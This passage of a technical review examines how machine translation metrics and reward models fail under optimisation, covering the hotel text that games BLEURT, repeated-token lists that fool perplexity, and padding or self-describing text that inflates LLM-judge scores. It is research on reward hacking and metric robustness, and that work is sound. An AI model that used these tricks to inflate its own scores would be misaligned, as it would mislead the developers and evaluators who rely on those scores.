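The retrained metric overtook chrF++ in one direction, but BLEU remained ahead in both. Similarly, for people's names, COMET improved in both directions but still trailed chrF++. The researchers concluded that adding synthetic examples is not enough to remove the weakness. Their measurements are somewhat more encouraging, since the metric's preference for correct digits grew more than tenfold.

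The last row of the first table shows a possible side effect. When the "translation" was just the German source, the original COMET lowered the score by 0.593, but the version with the largest penalty lowered it by only 0.306, about as much as for a single wrong digit in an English translation. From English to German, the reduction for copying the source fell from 1.449 to 0.852. This may be because a copied source keeps all its numbers and most of its names intact. But the version with the smallest penalty lowered the score for copying more than the original did, so chance may also have played a part.

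The usual check, correlation with human ratings of whole systems, would not have shown either the repair or the damage. On the 2020 competition data, the average correlation changed by no more than 0.006 for any of the three versions.

### Blaming the encoder

Amrhein and Sennrich attribute the remaining weakness to COMET's encoder, XLM-RoBERTa. If its vectors for "1970" and "1980" are nearly the same, fine-tuning on ratings may not be enough to separate them.

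Their evidence for this is indirect. They cite research showing that language models are poor at filling in missing numbers, such as how many legs a bird has. But a model can get that fact wrong and still represent 2 and 4 differently. Their results also rule out the strongest version of the explanation. The retrained metric lowers the score by 0.305 when one digit changes, so the difference between digits must affect the score.

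The synthetic data may have been too crude. Every damaged copy got the same penalty, whether the program had changed a year completely or misspelled a name by one letter. The largest penalty the researchers tried worked best. Human raters may also have overlooked wrong numbers in the original data, in which case some of the 640,000 real examples taught COMET to accept them. Amrhein and Sennrich raise this possibility but did not check it, and they accept that better synthetic data might succeed.

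The researchers tried shares of synthetic examples from 10 to 100 per cent, and 10 per cent worked best. They think that larger shares left the metric with too few undamaged translations for comparison.

The training settings may also have limited how much retraining helped. COMET made two passes through the data. Its encoder stayed frozen during the first pass, and the encoder's input embeddings stayed frozen during both. The encoder therefore had little chance to learn a better representation of numbers, and the experiment cannot show whether longer training would have produced one.

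### Synthetic examples in BLEURT and MetricX

The training data for BLEURT and MetricX included synthetic examples from the start. For BLEURT, Sellam and colleagues dropped random words from about 30 per cent of their artificial sentences to prepare the metric for truncated or empty output. These sentences had no human ratings, so BLEURT learned to predict automatic signals instead, including BLEU, BERTScore and a model's estimate of whether one sentence follows from the other.

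This training raised BLEURT's average rank correlation with human ratings on the 2017 competition from 0.598 to 0.625. That correlation does not directly test how BLEURT scores truncated or empty output, though. The hotel text also shows that a later version of BLEURT still overrated unrelated text, which the artificial pairs did not cover.

Juraska, Finkelstein and colleagues (2023), in *MetricX-23*, checked how often their metric scored a hypothesis identical to the reference higher than a machine translation. When they trained the metric on DA ratings alone, it did so in only 31 per cent of cases. They then added to the training data copies of references with the highest rating and empty translations with the lowest. About 10,000 such examples, or 1 per cent of the DA data, raised the figure to 91 per cent, and a larger share brought it close to 100. But the metric's agreement with people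 on individual segments fell slightly as the share grew.

The researchers also varied the training stage, DA or MQM, at which they added the examples.

| Stage with synthetic examples | Identical hypothesis scored above machine translation |
|---|---|
| Neither | 46.2% |
| DA stage only | 82.0% |
| MQM stage only | 91.9% |
| Both | 97.5% |

A metric trained only on MQM ratings, without synthetic examples, typically passed the test 80 to 90 per cent of the time. Training on DA ratings first lowered the pass rate to 46.2 per cent, so the better MQM ratings did not remove the weakness left by the earlier training. This is some of the clearest evidence that training data can cause a metric's failures, because the model was the same throughout and the figures are averages of three runs. However, a translation system cannot exploit this particular failure, because the metric underrates perfect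 translations and the system cannot copy a reference it has never seen.

In the next version, *MetricX-24*, Juraska, Deutsch and colleagues (2024) targeted failures that a system could produce. Their synthetic examples included fluent but unrelated texts, translations with too much or too little content, and translations with missing punctuation. The metric became much better at recognising empty, unrelated and truncated output, but no better at recognising missing punctuation.

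MetricX's improvement on unrelated texts supports the view that BLEURT has a universal translation because its training data lacked such examples. The hotel text is fluent but unrelated, and MetricX encodes the hypothesis and reference together, as BLEURT does, so adding examples of this kind seems to work in a metric with a similar design. But recognising a prepared set of unrelated texts is much easier than giving low scores to texts produced by a system trained to find one that scores well.

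In training runs by Liu and colleagues, MetricX-24 still rewarded output in the wrong language and copies of the source, despite the synthetic examples in its training data. It also rewarded a small model for writing its translation twice, although the synthetic data included translations with too much content.

MetricX-25 keeps a small share of synthetic examples in both training stages, but Juraska and colleagues do not measure their effect separately. They also added the names of the source and target languages to the input, to help the metric identify cases where text should stay untranslated or where two dialects are nearly identical. MetricX-24 lacked this information when it failed to penalise translations into the wrong language. It is unclear whether MetricX-25 uses it to penalise them, because none of the listed synthetic examples is a good translation into the wrong language.

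The same version has no upper limit on its error score because long passages can contain many errors. Most of the synthetic examples are single sentences, and the worst have an error score of 25, which the researchers consider reasonable for a very bad sentence. A long, honest translation with six major errors would score worse, at 30. The metric may not learn from these examples that an unrelated passage of several paragraphs deserves a much higher error score.

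Language models can also produce the ratings themselves. *Large Language Models as Annotators for Machine Translation Quality Estimation* (2026) describes a reference-free version of COMET trained on errors that a language model had marked. The researchers discarded the minor errors because the model flagged too many. The metric performed competitively for Chinese to English and English to German. Such ratings could make it cheaper to fill gaps in the data, but the metric may learn the language model's biases, and agreement with human ratings would not necessarily expose them.

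### Changing the target to correct for length

Zhang and colleagues used retraining to study why MetricX-24 gives lower scores to longer passages. They suspected a shortage of long, error-free examples. Instead of adding such examples, they changed what the metric had to predict:

error density = error score / length

The researchers retrained the metric to predict error density, then multiplied its prediction by the passage's length to get an ordinary error score. Human ratings of error density hardly depend on length, so the new training data linked length to poor quality less strongly. The retrained metric's scores fell less than the original's as passages grew beyond three segments, and its agreement with human ratings stayed within 1.5 points of the original's.

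This fits their explanation but does not rule out others. The new target corrects for length regardless of what caused the bias, so it might have helped even if the architecture had been responsible. Training the metric on additional long, error-free passages while keeping the original target would be a more direct test.

They also argue that model size does not cause the bias, because larger versions of MetricX-24 were no less biased. For translation out of English, the smallest version scored the shorter of two equally good translations higher in 51.6 per cent of cases, and the largest did so in 54.7 per cent. But a preference between translations of the same source is a different bias from the penalty for long passages, which might still depend on model size.

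### Ratings from an unfamiliar field

Most competition ratings cover a few kinds of text, such as news and online conversation. In *Fine-Tuned Machine Translation Metrics Struggle in Unseen Domains*, Zouhar, Ding and colleagues (2024) tested metrics on another kind, biomedical abstracts. They had specialists mark errors in translations of the abstracts, which gave about 25,000 judgements covering 21 systems and 11 translation directions.

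Correlations from different test sets are hard to compare, so the researchers measured each metric's lead over the average of three string-matching scores. COMET, UniTE and BLEURT led by much less on biomedical text than on competition text, and in some cases fell behind. BERTScore, which uses no human ratings, did not show this drop. COMET still agreed best with the specialists in absolute terms.

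Retraining suggested that the ratings were the cause. Adding 1,000 biomedical judgements to COMET's training data raised its rank correlation with the specialists from 0.287 to 0.313, and adding 6,000 raised it to 0.328, averaged over eight training runs. These results show that COMET's design can handle biomedical text. However, some of the gain may have come from familiarity with the particular systems, because the added judgements and the test came from the same collection.

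The researchers also tested the encoder. They trained XLM-RoBERTa further on biomedical text, so that it predicted such text better, and then built both BERTScore and COMET on it. BERTScore improved but COMET did not, so the ratings mattered more than the encoder for this weakness. The result does not refute Amrhein and Sennrich's explanation for wrong numbers, since an encoder can learn medical vocabulary without representing digits more distinctly.

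### Created, reduced and remaining weaknesses

Retraining metrics on altered data has created several biases: a general shift in scores, a preference for a particular year, and a tendency to rate a perfect translation below a machine's. It has also greatly reduced several failures, including COMET's insensitivity to wrong digits and MetricX's failure to penalize empty and unrelated output. These results are strong evidence that training data causes such failures, at least for those that people can describe and turn into examples. The same method did not fix the problem with missing punctuation, and choosing translations with COMET still produced more wrong numbers than choosing them with BLEU.

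The evidence that retraining helps is weaker for systems that search for high scores. Most of these experiments tested the retrained metric on prepared examples or compared its scores with human ratings. Amrhein and Sennrich also used their retrained metric to select translations, where retraining seemed to fix the problem less completely than in the direct test. Liu and colleagues trained a system against a metric whose training data already included synthetic examples, and the system found failures that those examples did not cover. Nobody in these studies retrained BLEURT with unrelated texts and then repeated the run that produced the hotel text.

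## Comparing metrics built in different ways

Retraining shows how data can affect a metric. Researchers can study the effect of design by running differently built metrics through the same test. Such comparisons are the natural evidence for the second cause of exploitable weaknesses that Yan and colleagues named, the metric paradigm.

Metrics from different paradigms are hard to compare because they nearly always differ in other ways too. BARTScore and BLEURT have different formulas and different pre-trained models, and only BLEURT was trained on human ratings. It helps to treat a paradigm as a set of features: scoring by generation probability, comparing whole texts instead of words, reducing quality to one number, and building on a particular pre-trained model. Comparisons are most informative when they change one feature and hold the others fixed.

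### Ordinary errors and synthetic damage

*DEMETR* (Karpinska, Raj and colleagues, 2022) took good machine translations from ten languages into English and made one controlled change to each. The resulting 31,000 examples cover 35 kinds of change, from a missing full stop to a wrong number or an unrelated sentence. A metric passes an example if it scores the original translation above the damaged one. The second column of figures covers only critical errors, such as a replaced name or a reversed meaning.

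| Metric | How it scores | All changes | Critical errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prism | Generation probability | 98.9% | 98.7% |
| BERTScore | Matching embeddings | 98.1% | 98.1% |
| BLEURT-20 | Regression | 98.1% | 98.8% |
| Prism, reference-free | Generation probability | 97.6% | 96.7% |
| COMET | Regression | 94.8% | 96.2% |
| BARTScore | Generation probability | 88.2% | 95.1% |
| chrF | Matching strings | 87.5% | 91.1% |
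| COMET, reference-free | Regression | 85.2% | 84.5% |
| BLEU | Matching strings | 78.7% | 80.3% |

Most of the learned metrics did far better than the string-matching ones, so learned metrics are not less reliable in general. A metric's paradigm is also a poor predictor of how well it does here. The best metrics from three paradigms are within a point of one another, while Prism and BARTScore, which both score by generation probability, are almost 11 points apart. Much of that gap may be due to the underlying models, since Prism takes its probabilities from a translation model for 39 languages and BARTScore takes them from BART.

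The reference-free version of COMET did no better than chance at telling unrelated translations from real ones, while Prism's almost always succeeded. The metrics' formulas may be part of the reason. Prism uses a translation model, which gives a low probability to a sentence unrelated to the source because it has learned from matching sentence pairs. COMET is fitted to ratings of genuine translations, so it penalizes such a sentence only if its training examples teach it to.

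BLEURT passed every DEMETR test that used unrelated or shuffled text, even though it has a universal translation in German, meaning a sentence that it scores highly whatever the reference says. DEMETR covers only translation into English, where training a translation model to maximize BLEURT did not cause a collapse.

He, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation*, ran a broader set of stress tests on translations, summaries and open-ended text. They damaged human-written text on purpose, and a metric failed if its average score did not fall. Their catalogue includes these failures:

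| Damage | Some of the metrics that failed |
|---|---|
| End of the text cut off | BERTScore, BARTScore, reference-free COMET and Prism |
| Source copied as the output | Reference-free COMET, BARTScore |
| Repetition | BARTScore, perplexity under GPT-2 |
| Common phrases strung together at random | Perplexity under GPT-2 and RoBERTa |
| Output that claims to be good | UniEval, a metric for summaries |

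Only scores based on probability failed on repetition and strings of common phrases, which supports the view that the formula causes those failures. Metrics of several designs failed on truncation. BLEU passed every translation test but did poorly on DEMETR. The two studies measure different things, and BLEU's average can fall reliably over a test set even if the scores for many individual sentences don't reflect the error.

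### Generation probability and predictable text

Yan and colleagues blamed BARTScore's collapse on a formula that favours easily generated text. Franca and Tong (2026), in *Hacking Generative Perplexity*, examined what such a formula rewards when there is no source or reference to constrain the text. They studied diffusion language models, which refine many positions in a passage at once instead of adding one token at a time. Computing the probability that such a model assigns to a text is generally impractical, so developers generate samples and score them with another model, usually GPT-2. For samples x of L tokens and a scoring model R,

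generative perplexity = exp(−(1/L) × average of log R(x))

Lower values are better. The average in this formula has two parts:

−average of log R(x) = H(G) + D(G‖R)

H(G) is the entropy of the generator G, which measures how varied its samples are. D(G‖R) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far G's distribution is from R's. A generator can therefore improve its score by becoming more like R or by producing less variety. The best score goes to a generator that always produces the single text with the highest probability under R. That generator scores better than a perfect copy of R, because the copy would sometimes produce less probable texts.

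Franca and Tong then built four untrained generators. One lists the 400 most common tokens of a corpus in order of frequency, then repeats the list. On passages of 1,024 tokens from the OpenWebText corpus, this generator had a generative perplexity of 19.6. Real text scored 17.1, and Plaid, a trained diffusion model with 1.3 billion parameters, scored 20.7. On the shorter passages of the LM1B corpus, a list of 64 tokens scored 29.4, far better than real text at 56.9 and the best trained model at 72.1.

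The list is hard to predict the first time through, but after that GPT-2 can predict each token from the previous round. A perplexity of 19.6 means an average log-probability of −2.98 per token. If GPT-2 predicted the 624 repeated tokens with certainty, the first 400 could each have a probability of only about 1 in 2,000 and the text would still have a perplexity of 19.6.

Developers often also report the entropy of the tokens within each sample to try to catch repetitive output. The list passes this check, scoring 5.93 compared with 5.48 for real text, because no single token dominates and the check cannot detect that every sample is the same.

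Translation metrics are harder to fool in this way because the score s also depends on the source x and the reference r. For any such metric,

largest over h of [average of s(h; x, r)] ≤ average of [largest over h of s(h; x, r)]

The left side is the best score a system can achieve with one fixed text h for all sources, and the right side is the best it can achieve by choosing a text for each source. The two are equal only if a single text is the best choice for every source, so collapsing to one text is optimal only when the metric depends little on the source.

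The stress tests fit this reasoning. He et al. randomly strung together the ten most common four-token sequences in a Wikipedia corpus, and GPT-2 gave the resulting text a perplexity of 4.5, compared with 25.6 for real paragraphs. Similar texts did not get inflated scores from the translation and summarization metrics, probably because the texts matched neither the source nor the reference.

Repetition is harder to guard against, since each copy of "Mallorca!" makes the next one more probable regardless of the source text. Even so, He and colleagues list every variant of BARTScore as failing on repetition but do not list Prism, which also averages log-probabilities. The comparison is loose because they tested Prism only on translations but BARTScore on summaries too. It still suggests that averaging log-probabilities can reward predictable text, and that the underlying model affects how easily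 a system can exploit this.

### The same design with and without ratings

BARTScore and Prism learn nothing from human ratings, so a comparison with COMET confuses the effect of the formula with the effect of the ratings. Vamvas, Domhan and colleagues (2023), in *Trained MT Metrics Learn to Cope with Machine-translated References*, separated the two by training Prism on ratings and leaving its scoring formula unchanged:

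Prism = ½ S(hypothesis | reference) + ½ S(reference | hypothesis)

S is the average log-probability per token. The researchers turned expert MQM ratings into about 280,000 pairs of translations in which an annotator had preferred one to the other. For each pair, training reduced the loss

max(0, 0.1 − S(better) + S(worse))

which reaches zero once the better translation leads by 0.1. They applied this loss in both directions of the formula and added a little ordinary translation training to keep the model stable.

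References produced by machines instead of human translators usually make a metric less accurate, because they tend to follow the source closely and resemble other machine output. The test used machine translations in which no annotator had found an error. The table gives the average relative loss of accuracy when these replaced the human references for news texts.

| Metric | Trained on ratings | Loss on single segments | Loss on whole systems |
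|---|---|---|---|
| chrF | No | 19.7% | 17.1% |
| Prism | No | 4.9% | 16.8% |
| Prism after training | Yes | 2.3% | 11.9% |
| COMET | Yes | 3.2% | 1.1% |

Prism's added training did not include transcripts of TED talks, but its loss on single segments from them still fell from 19.7 to 5.2 per cent. Training on ratings therefore made Prism more robust without changing its design. Comparing only the original Prism with COMET might have made COMET's architecture seem responsible for the whole difference.

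Vamvas and colleagues describe the two versions of Prism as differing only in training data. But the training objective also changed, because the original model was trained to translate and the new one was also trained to rank. The data may therefore not explain all of the improvement. Coping with machine-made references is also different from resisting a system that searches for high scores. The trained version still averages log-probabilities, and these tests do not show whether training on ratings reduced its tendency to score repeated words highly.

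### Two regression metrics and one collapse

BLEURT and COMET are both regression metrics, and Yan and colleagues trained translation systems against both in the same way. Only BLEURT led to a collapse, so the regression paradigm alone cannot explain it. The paradigm alone also cannot explain why BLEURT, with the same weights, led to a collapse in translation into German and Chinese but not into English.

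UniTE did not collapse even in the version that, like BLEURT, uses only the hypothesis and the reference. This weakens the possible explanation that COMET was protected by a more specific design feature, its use of the source. When Yan and colleagues optimised an English-to-German system for this version of UniTE, the system's UniTE score rose by 19 per cent and its COMET score by 3 per cent. Its BLEU score fell by 32 per cent, whereas optimising for BLEURT reduced BLEU to zero.

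Another difference is that COMET condenses each text into a separate vector, while BLEURT encodes the hypothesis and the reference together. *Learning Compact Metrics for MT* (Pu, Chung and colleagues, 2021) describes the same joint encoding in the design behind BLEURT-20, the version used in the experiment. If separate vectors were the main problem, COMET should have collapsed instead of BLEURT. BERTScore, which matches words explicitly, was stable, but so were COMET and UniTE, so explicit word matching is evidently not necessary for stability in this test.

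The difference in training data is a more promising explanation. Google trained BLEURT-20 on about 430,000 human ratings from 2015 to 2019 and about 160,000 synthetic pairs, according to its page *BLEURT Checkpoints*. The synthetic pairs include perfect examples, in which the hypothesis is a copy of the reference, and "catastrophic" ones made of randomly sampled tokens. A metric can learn to give random tokens low scores because they are not fluent, without comparing them to the reference. The hotel text is mostly fluent, so the catastrophic examples would have done little to lower its score. Pu and colleagues describe a very similar set of ratings as heavily skewed towards English, which fits the absence of a collapse in English.

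These details make it more likely that missing examples are the cause, but they do not prove it. They also weaken Yan and colleagues' suggestion that BLEURT had learned from frequent hotel reviews, since neither kind of synthetic pair would train a metric to favour such reviews.

The best defence of the regression paradigm is that it makes a universal translation possible but not inevitable. BLEU's formula always gives zero to a hypothesis that shares no words with the reference. A regression metric has no such rule, so only training examples can lower its score for an unrelated pair. COMET's hub text supports this defence because it shows that COMET has a similar weakness that the training runs did not expose.

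On this view, regression explains why the whole group of metrics is vulnerable, while the data, the pre-trained model and the translation system determine which text games a metric and whether a given run finds it. This is plausible, but regression alone does little to explain any particular failure, since the metrics that collapsed and those that did not all use it.

### One number for quality

Every metric discussed here produces a single number, so that cannot explain why one fails and another doesn't. A single number can still hide errors, though. BERTScore combines precision and recall, and He and colleagues found that cutting off the end of a summary raised its precision and lowered its recall. If, for example, both start at 0.40 and change to 0.48 and 0.34, the combined score is 2 × 0.48 × 0.34 / 0.82, or still about 0.40, even though part of the summary is missing. Precision probably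 rose because the early parts of two summaries of the same article tend to overlap more than the later parts.

A single number also mixes errors of very different importance. Karpinska and colleagues measured sensitivity as

sensitivity = fall in score for the error / fall in score for an empty translation

Across the learned metrics, sensitivity to a wrong number ranged from 0.004 to 0.07. Sensitivity to repeating the last word four times, which a reader can easily ignore, ranged from 0.09 to 0.72. BERTScore had a sensitivity of 0.044 to a wrong number and 0.33 to lowercasing the whole sentence.

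Amrhein and Sennrich found the same insensitivity to numbers in COMET and considered rare training examples as a possible cause. BERTScore was not trained on ratings, so they cannot explain its insensitivity. Averaging over words is part of the explanation. The test sentences have about 20 words, so one wrong word changes the average by about a twentieth, whether it is a death toll or an adverb.

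Combining qualities also lets fluency make up for a wrong meaning. Google Research says on BLEURT's release page that the metric should in principle measure whether the meaning is right, because most annotators were asked to judge that. In practice, their answers were closely related to fluency, and the synthetic data further blurred the difference between meaning and fluency.

Reporting several scores is not enough to prevent gaming when they all come from the same model, because one trick can raise several of them at once. UniEval scores summaries separately for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance by asking a language model a yes-or-no question about each. He et al. replaced the summaries with a short text that only answered "yes" and described itself as coherent, consistent and relevant. This text averaged 0.905 over the four scores, compared with 0.864 for real summaries. Relevance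 rose from 0.781 to 0.900, although the text did not mention the article.

### The pre-trained model

The clearest evidence that an encoder can cause a weakness in a metric comes from MAUVE, which compares the embeddings of a collection of generated texts with those of human texts. A score of 1 means the collections look alike. He et al. kept MAUVE's formula and changed only the encoder, the model that supplies the embeddings. They then replaced ten consecutive tokens with random ones in each paragraph of about 256 tokens.

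| Position of the random tokens | MAUVE with GPT-2 | MAUVE with RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.961 | 0.969 |
| Start | 0.949 | 0.037 |
| Middle | 0.898 | 0.100 |
| End | 0.005 | 0.036 |

With GPT-2, MAUVE's score hardly changed in response to nonsense unless it came at the end. This weakness comes from combining GPT-2 with a metric that uses only the last token's embedding. GPT-2 attends mostly to nearby tokens, so that embedding contains little information about the start of the passage, whereas RoBERTa attends to important tokens throughout.

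Franca and Tong reached a similar conclusion about scores that compare collections of texts. With the same encoder, four formulas ranked the generators almost identically. Changing the encoder moved one generator from second place to ninth.

A pre-trained model can also favour its own text or that of related models. He et al. had three sizes of GPT-2 continue Wikipedia passages and scored the results by perplexity, where lower is better. The small GPT-2 gave its own text a perplexity of 21.1 and the large GPT-2's text 24.4. OPT, a model from another family, reversed the ranking, giving the small model's text 24.2 and the large model's 17.2. BART and T5 likewise gave higher scores to summaries from models in their own families. This is a concern for entries such as UvA-MT, in which the same model translates and scores.

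In training runs by Yan and colleagues, scores from the translation metrics COMET and UniTE moved closely together, as did scores from BLEURT and BERTScore. For translation out of English, the correlation between BLEURT and BERTScore was still 0.82 despite BLEURT's collapse. Yan and colleagues conclude that metrics behave alike when they share a pre-trained model. They list XLM-RoBERTa as the model for COMET and UniTE, and BERT as the model for BLEURT and BERTScore.

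The second pair does not fit this explanation. Yan and colleagues used BLEURT-20, whose encoder, according to *BLEURT Checkpoints*, is RemBERT, a multilingual model with 32 layers. Only the older, English-only versions of BLEURT use the original BERT. RemBERT is a later extension of multilingual BERT, so it is related to BERTScore's encoder but is not the same model. For BERTScore, Yan and colleagues list both BERT and RoBERTa.

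That leaves COMET and UniTE as the only pair with the same encoder, and both are also regression metrics trained on human ratings. The correlations probably include runs in which nearly every score collapsed together, which would make any two metrics look more alike. A shared encoder may well produce shared weaknesses, but these correlations are weak evidence for that, and the MAUVE experiment is much stronger evidence.

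### Language-model judges and mutual information

Prompting a language model to judge text requires neither a fixed formula nor regression on ratings. Such judges are good at rejecting nonsense. Franca and Tong had four language models compare samples in pairs, and three of them ranked all the untrained generators, including the repeating word list, below every trained model. The fourth, MiniMax-M3, rated so many pairs as ties that its ranking was not very informative.

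Judges do worse when someone alters a sensible text to raise its score. *Scoring Rules! Statistical and Strategic Alignment for Text Evaluation Metrics* proposes three tests for any metric that uses a reference. The metric's scores should correlate with human ratings, fall when a text loses relevant information, and not rise when someone changes the text without adding such information. The changes included rephrasing, adding filler sentences, and making every claim more extreme or more hedged. The texts were peer reviews, summaries and answers to questions, not translations.

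The study compares judges with metrics based on mutual information, a measure of how much one text reveals about another. One version, for a candidate text X and a reference Y, is

I(X; Y) = ½ × Σ |p(x, y) − p(x) p(y)|

This is zero if the candidate gives no clue as to which reference belongs to it. Its main attraction is a theorem called the data-processing inequality. If someone turns X into X′ without learning anything more about Y, then

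I(X′; Y) ≤ I(X; Y)

Rewording or padding therefore cannot raise the true mutual information. Nobody can compute it exactly for real texts, so the metrics estimate it. TVD-MI asks a language model whether the candidate and its reference describe the same thing, asks again with a reference y⁻ from an unrelated task, and subtracts:

score = T(x, y) − T(x, y⁻)

T depends on the model's yes or no answer. A new version splits each reference into separate statements and checks whether the candidate supports them. GEM, an older metric, uses generation probability instead. Its score, log p(y | x) − log p(y), measures how much the candidate x helps a model predict the reference y, so a candidate doesn't score higher just because it is easy to generate.

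| Metric | Correlation with ratings of summaries | Losses of information missed, of 37 | Successful manipulations, of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini as judge | 0.477 | 5 | 19 |
| GPT-4o-mini as judge | 0.452 | 10 | 26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 as judge | 0.450 | 4 | 18 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 as judge | 0.400 | 5 | 20 |
| Statement-level mutual information | 0.208 | 3 | 0 |
| TVD-MI | 0.140 | 15 | 0 |
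| GEM | 0.138 | 5 | 7 |

The judges agreed best with people and were the easiest to manipulate. Claude Haiku 4.5 provides the most direct test of the design because the study used it both as a judge and inside the mutual-information metrics. Of the 30 manipulations, 20 succeeded when it was a judge and none did when it only had to match texts with references. Changing the scoring rule can therefore remove a weakness without a better model. This is stronger evidence that a metric's design is a cause of the weakness than any comparison between BLEURT and COMET.

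Some of the judges' apparent failures may be reasonable scoring, since rephrasing can make a review clearer and readers may value that. But 13 to 19 of the 23 manipulations that didn't involve rephrasing also worked. Adding sentences with no content raised GPT-4o-mini's scores on all three sets of reviews. These judges are older than the models that led the 2026 translation competition, and newer models may be harder to manipulate.

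A metric can also resist manipulation because it reacts to few changes in a text. A metric that gave every text the same score would pass all 30 manipulation tests but miss all 37 losses of information. TVD-MI missed 15 of these losses, so its robustness may come partly from insensitivity. The statement-level metric missed only three, so insensitivity does not explain its result. However, its agreement with people on summaries is less than half that of the best judge.

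The theorem protects the true mutual information, but a metric only estimates it. Suppose the average estimate is never off by more than ε, for the original texts X or for the manipulated texts X′. Then

average score of X′ ≤ I(X′; Y) + ε ≤ I(X; Y) + ε ≤ average score of X + 2ε

A manipulation can therefore raise the average score by at most 2ε. This is a strong guarantee only if ε is small for every text a system might produce, including texts unlike those the language model handles well. The 30 tests used manipulations the researchers had chosen in advance. A system trained against the metric would be rewarded for finding the texts with the largest errors, and *Scoring Rules!* leaves testing against such a system to future work.

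## Why a score fitted to limited data fails under selection

A metric's training data and design determine which texts it overrates. Whether those texts appear in a system's output also depends on optimisation pressure, meaning how hard a developer searches, selects or trains for a high score. When a developer picks the highest-scoring of N candidate translations, the pressure grows with N. In training methods such as minimum risk training (MRT), it grows with the number of steps and with how far the system is allowed to move from its starting point.

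Most of the theory concerns reward models, but it also applies to translation metrics because, as Gehrmann points out, both do the same job. The theory assumes only a score, a true quality that the score approximates, and a procedure that favours high scores.

### Ordinary noise

Suppose that a candidate's score is the sum of its quality and an independent error, each normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The score then has a standard deviation of √2 and a correlation of 0.71 with quality. The largest of 100 draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so the highest-scoring of 100 candidates has an average score of 2.51 × √2, or about 3.55. Quality and error have equal variance, so each contributes half of that score on average, and the real gain in quality is about 1.77.

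In general,

gain in quality = gain in score × var(quality) / (var(quality) + var(error))

Animal breeders use the same formula to predict how much of a selected parent's advantage its offspring will inherit.

With a perfect metric, the developer would need only 16 candidates instead of 100 to gain 1.77. The noise also makes the developer overestimate the gain by a factor of two. But selection still helps, and a larger N helps more. As long as the error is independent of quality, a better text is at least as likely as a worse one to pass any given threshold, so the texts that pass cannot be worse on average than the rest.

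Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, tested this formula on language models that rewrote their own instructions. They used a program to score several rewrites on a small set of tasks, then checked the highest-scoring one on other tasks. When the small set had 16 tasks, that rewrite's real advantage over the others was only 1 to 51 per cent of its measured advantage, depending on the model and the task. The formula predicted this share with an average error of 0.064.

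The researchers also describe how noise alone can do harm. If nearly every candidate is slightly worse than the current version, and the program keeps any candidate that happens to score higher on a fresh set of tasks, quality gradually declines while every step looks like a gain. Most of the rewrites after the first round were harmful, but this decline did not appear in the researchers' preregistered runs.

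### A gap in the training data

Now suppose that one output in 10,000 belongs to a class that is missing from the metric's training data. The metric gives these texts a score of 8, but their quality is −3. The chance that N samples include at least one of them is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)ᴺ

An ordinary text almost never scores 8, so a text from this class wins whenever it appears.

| Candidates | Score of the best, noise only | Quality of the best, noise only | Chance of an overrated text | Quality of the best, with the overrated class |
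|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 0.1% | 1.08 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.0% | 1.73 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 9.5% | 1.79 |
| 10,000 | 5.45 | 2.72 | 63.2% | −0.89 |

With up to 1,000 candidates, the overrated class lowers the quality of the selected text somewhat, but selecting by score still beats picking at random. With 10,000 candidates, the selected text is on average worse than one picked at random. Its average score has meanwhile risen from 4.9 to 7.1, so a developer who watches only the metric sees steady progress.

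A normal evaluation would hardly detect this class, because it lowers the correlation between score and quality only from 0.707 to 0.704. Nine out of ten test sets of 1,000 rated translations would contain no such text, and a test set would need about 30,000 ratings to have a 95 per cent chance of including one. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a similar example with only three possible outputs. The overrated output has a probability of 2 per cent, and the score correlates positively with quality until optimisation shifts probability towards that output.

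Training can take longer than sampling to find such a text. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) studied a simplified form of policy-gradient training, which works much like MRT. If the score is wrong only for texts that the starting system very rarely produces, training on it gives nearly the same system as training on true quality. But the longer training lasts, the rarer those texts must be at the start, with the required rarity growing exponentially.

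Some metric errors provably help training. Training can stall for a long time on a mediocre text that the system produces often, and a metric that underrates this text steers the system away from it.

### The types of Goodhart's law

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to break down when policymakers use them for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave the idea its best-known form: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this can happen. The examples in the table are from translation.

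| Type | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Selection favours lucky errors along with quality | The best of 100 candidates under a noisy metric |
| Extremal | Selection leads to texts unlike those for which the score tracked quality | The hotel text that BLEURT overrates |
| Causal | Somebody changes a feature that accompanies quality but does not produce it | The year tag that raised COMET's scores |
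| Adversarial | Somebody with other goals takes advantage of the metric | A team that enters a hub text in a competition |

Regressional errors are unavoidable with any inexact metric, but they are the easiest to correct for. *Embedded Agency* (2019) recommends Bayesian reasoning, which in the noise example means halving every score. This corrects the estimates of quality but does not change the ranking of the candidates, so the search is no more efficient.

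Halving the scores would not help with the overrated class, because its error is unrelated to the average noise. To correct that error, a developer would have to know how the metric behaves on texts that nobody has rated. Manheim and Garrabrant attribute extremal failures to too few observations, an overly simple model, or a relationship that changes outside the observed range. Too few observations can leave a distribution bias, and an overly simple model is a design fault. Their classification is therefore compatible with both causes that Yan and colleagues proposed, and does not support one over the other.

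### What accuracy on ordinary outputs guarantees

A metric can have a small average error and still perform badly under selection. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, studied a score whose average squared error on a system's ordinary outputs is ε². Picking the best of N samples makes any given text at most N times as likely as it was before. A standard inequality then gives

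average size of the error in the chosen text ≤ √(N × ε²)

On a scale from 0 to 1 with ε = 0.1, the limit is 0.1 for one sample and 1 for 100 samples. A limit of 1 spans the whole scale, so the guarantee rules nothing out.

Huang and colleagues prove that, for some combinations of system, metric and true quality, the loss from selection does grow almost as fast as √(N × ε²), so the problem is not just the result of a loose calculation. In these cases, the metric's errors lie in texts too rare to affect its average accuracy much. The class in the example above similarly raises the average squared error only from 1 to 1.012. This growth rate is a worst case, and a particular metric may do far better.

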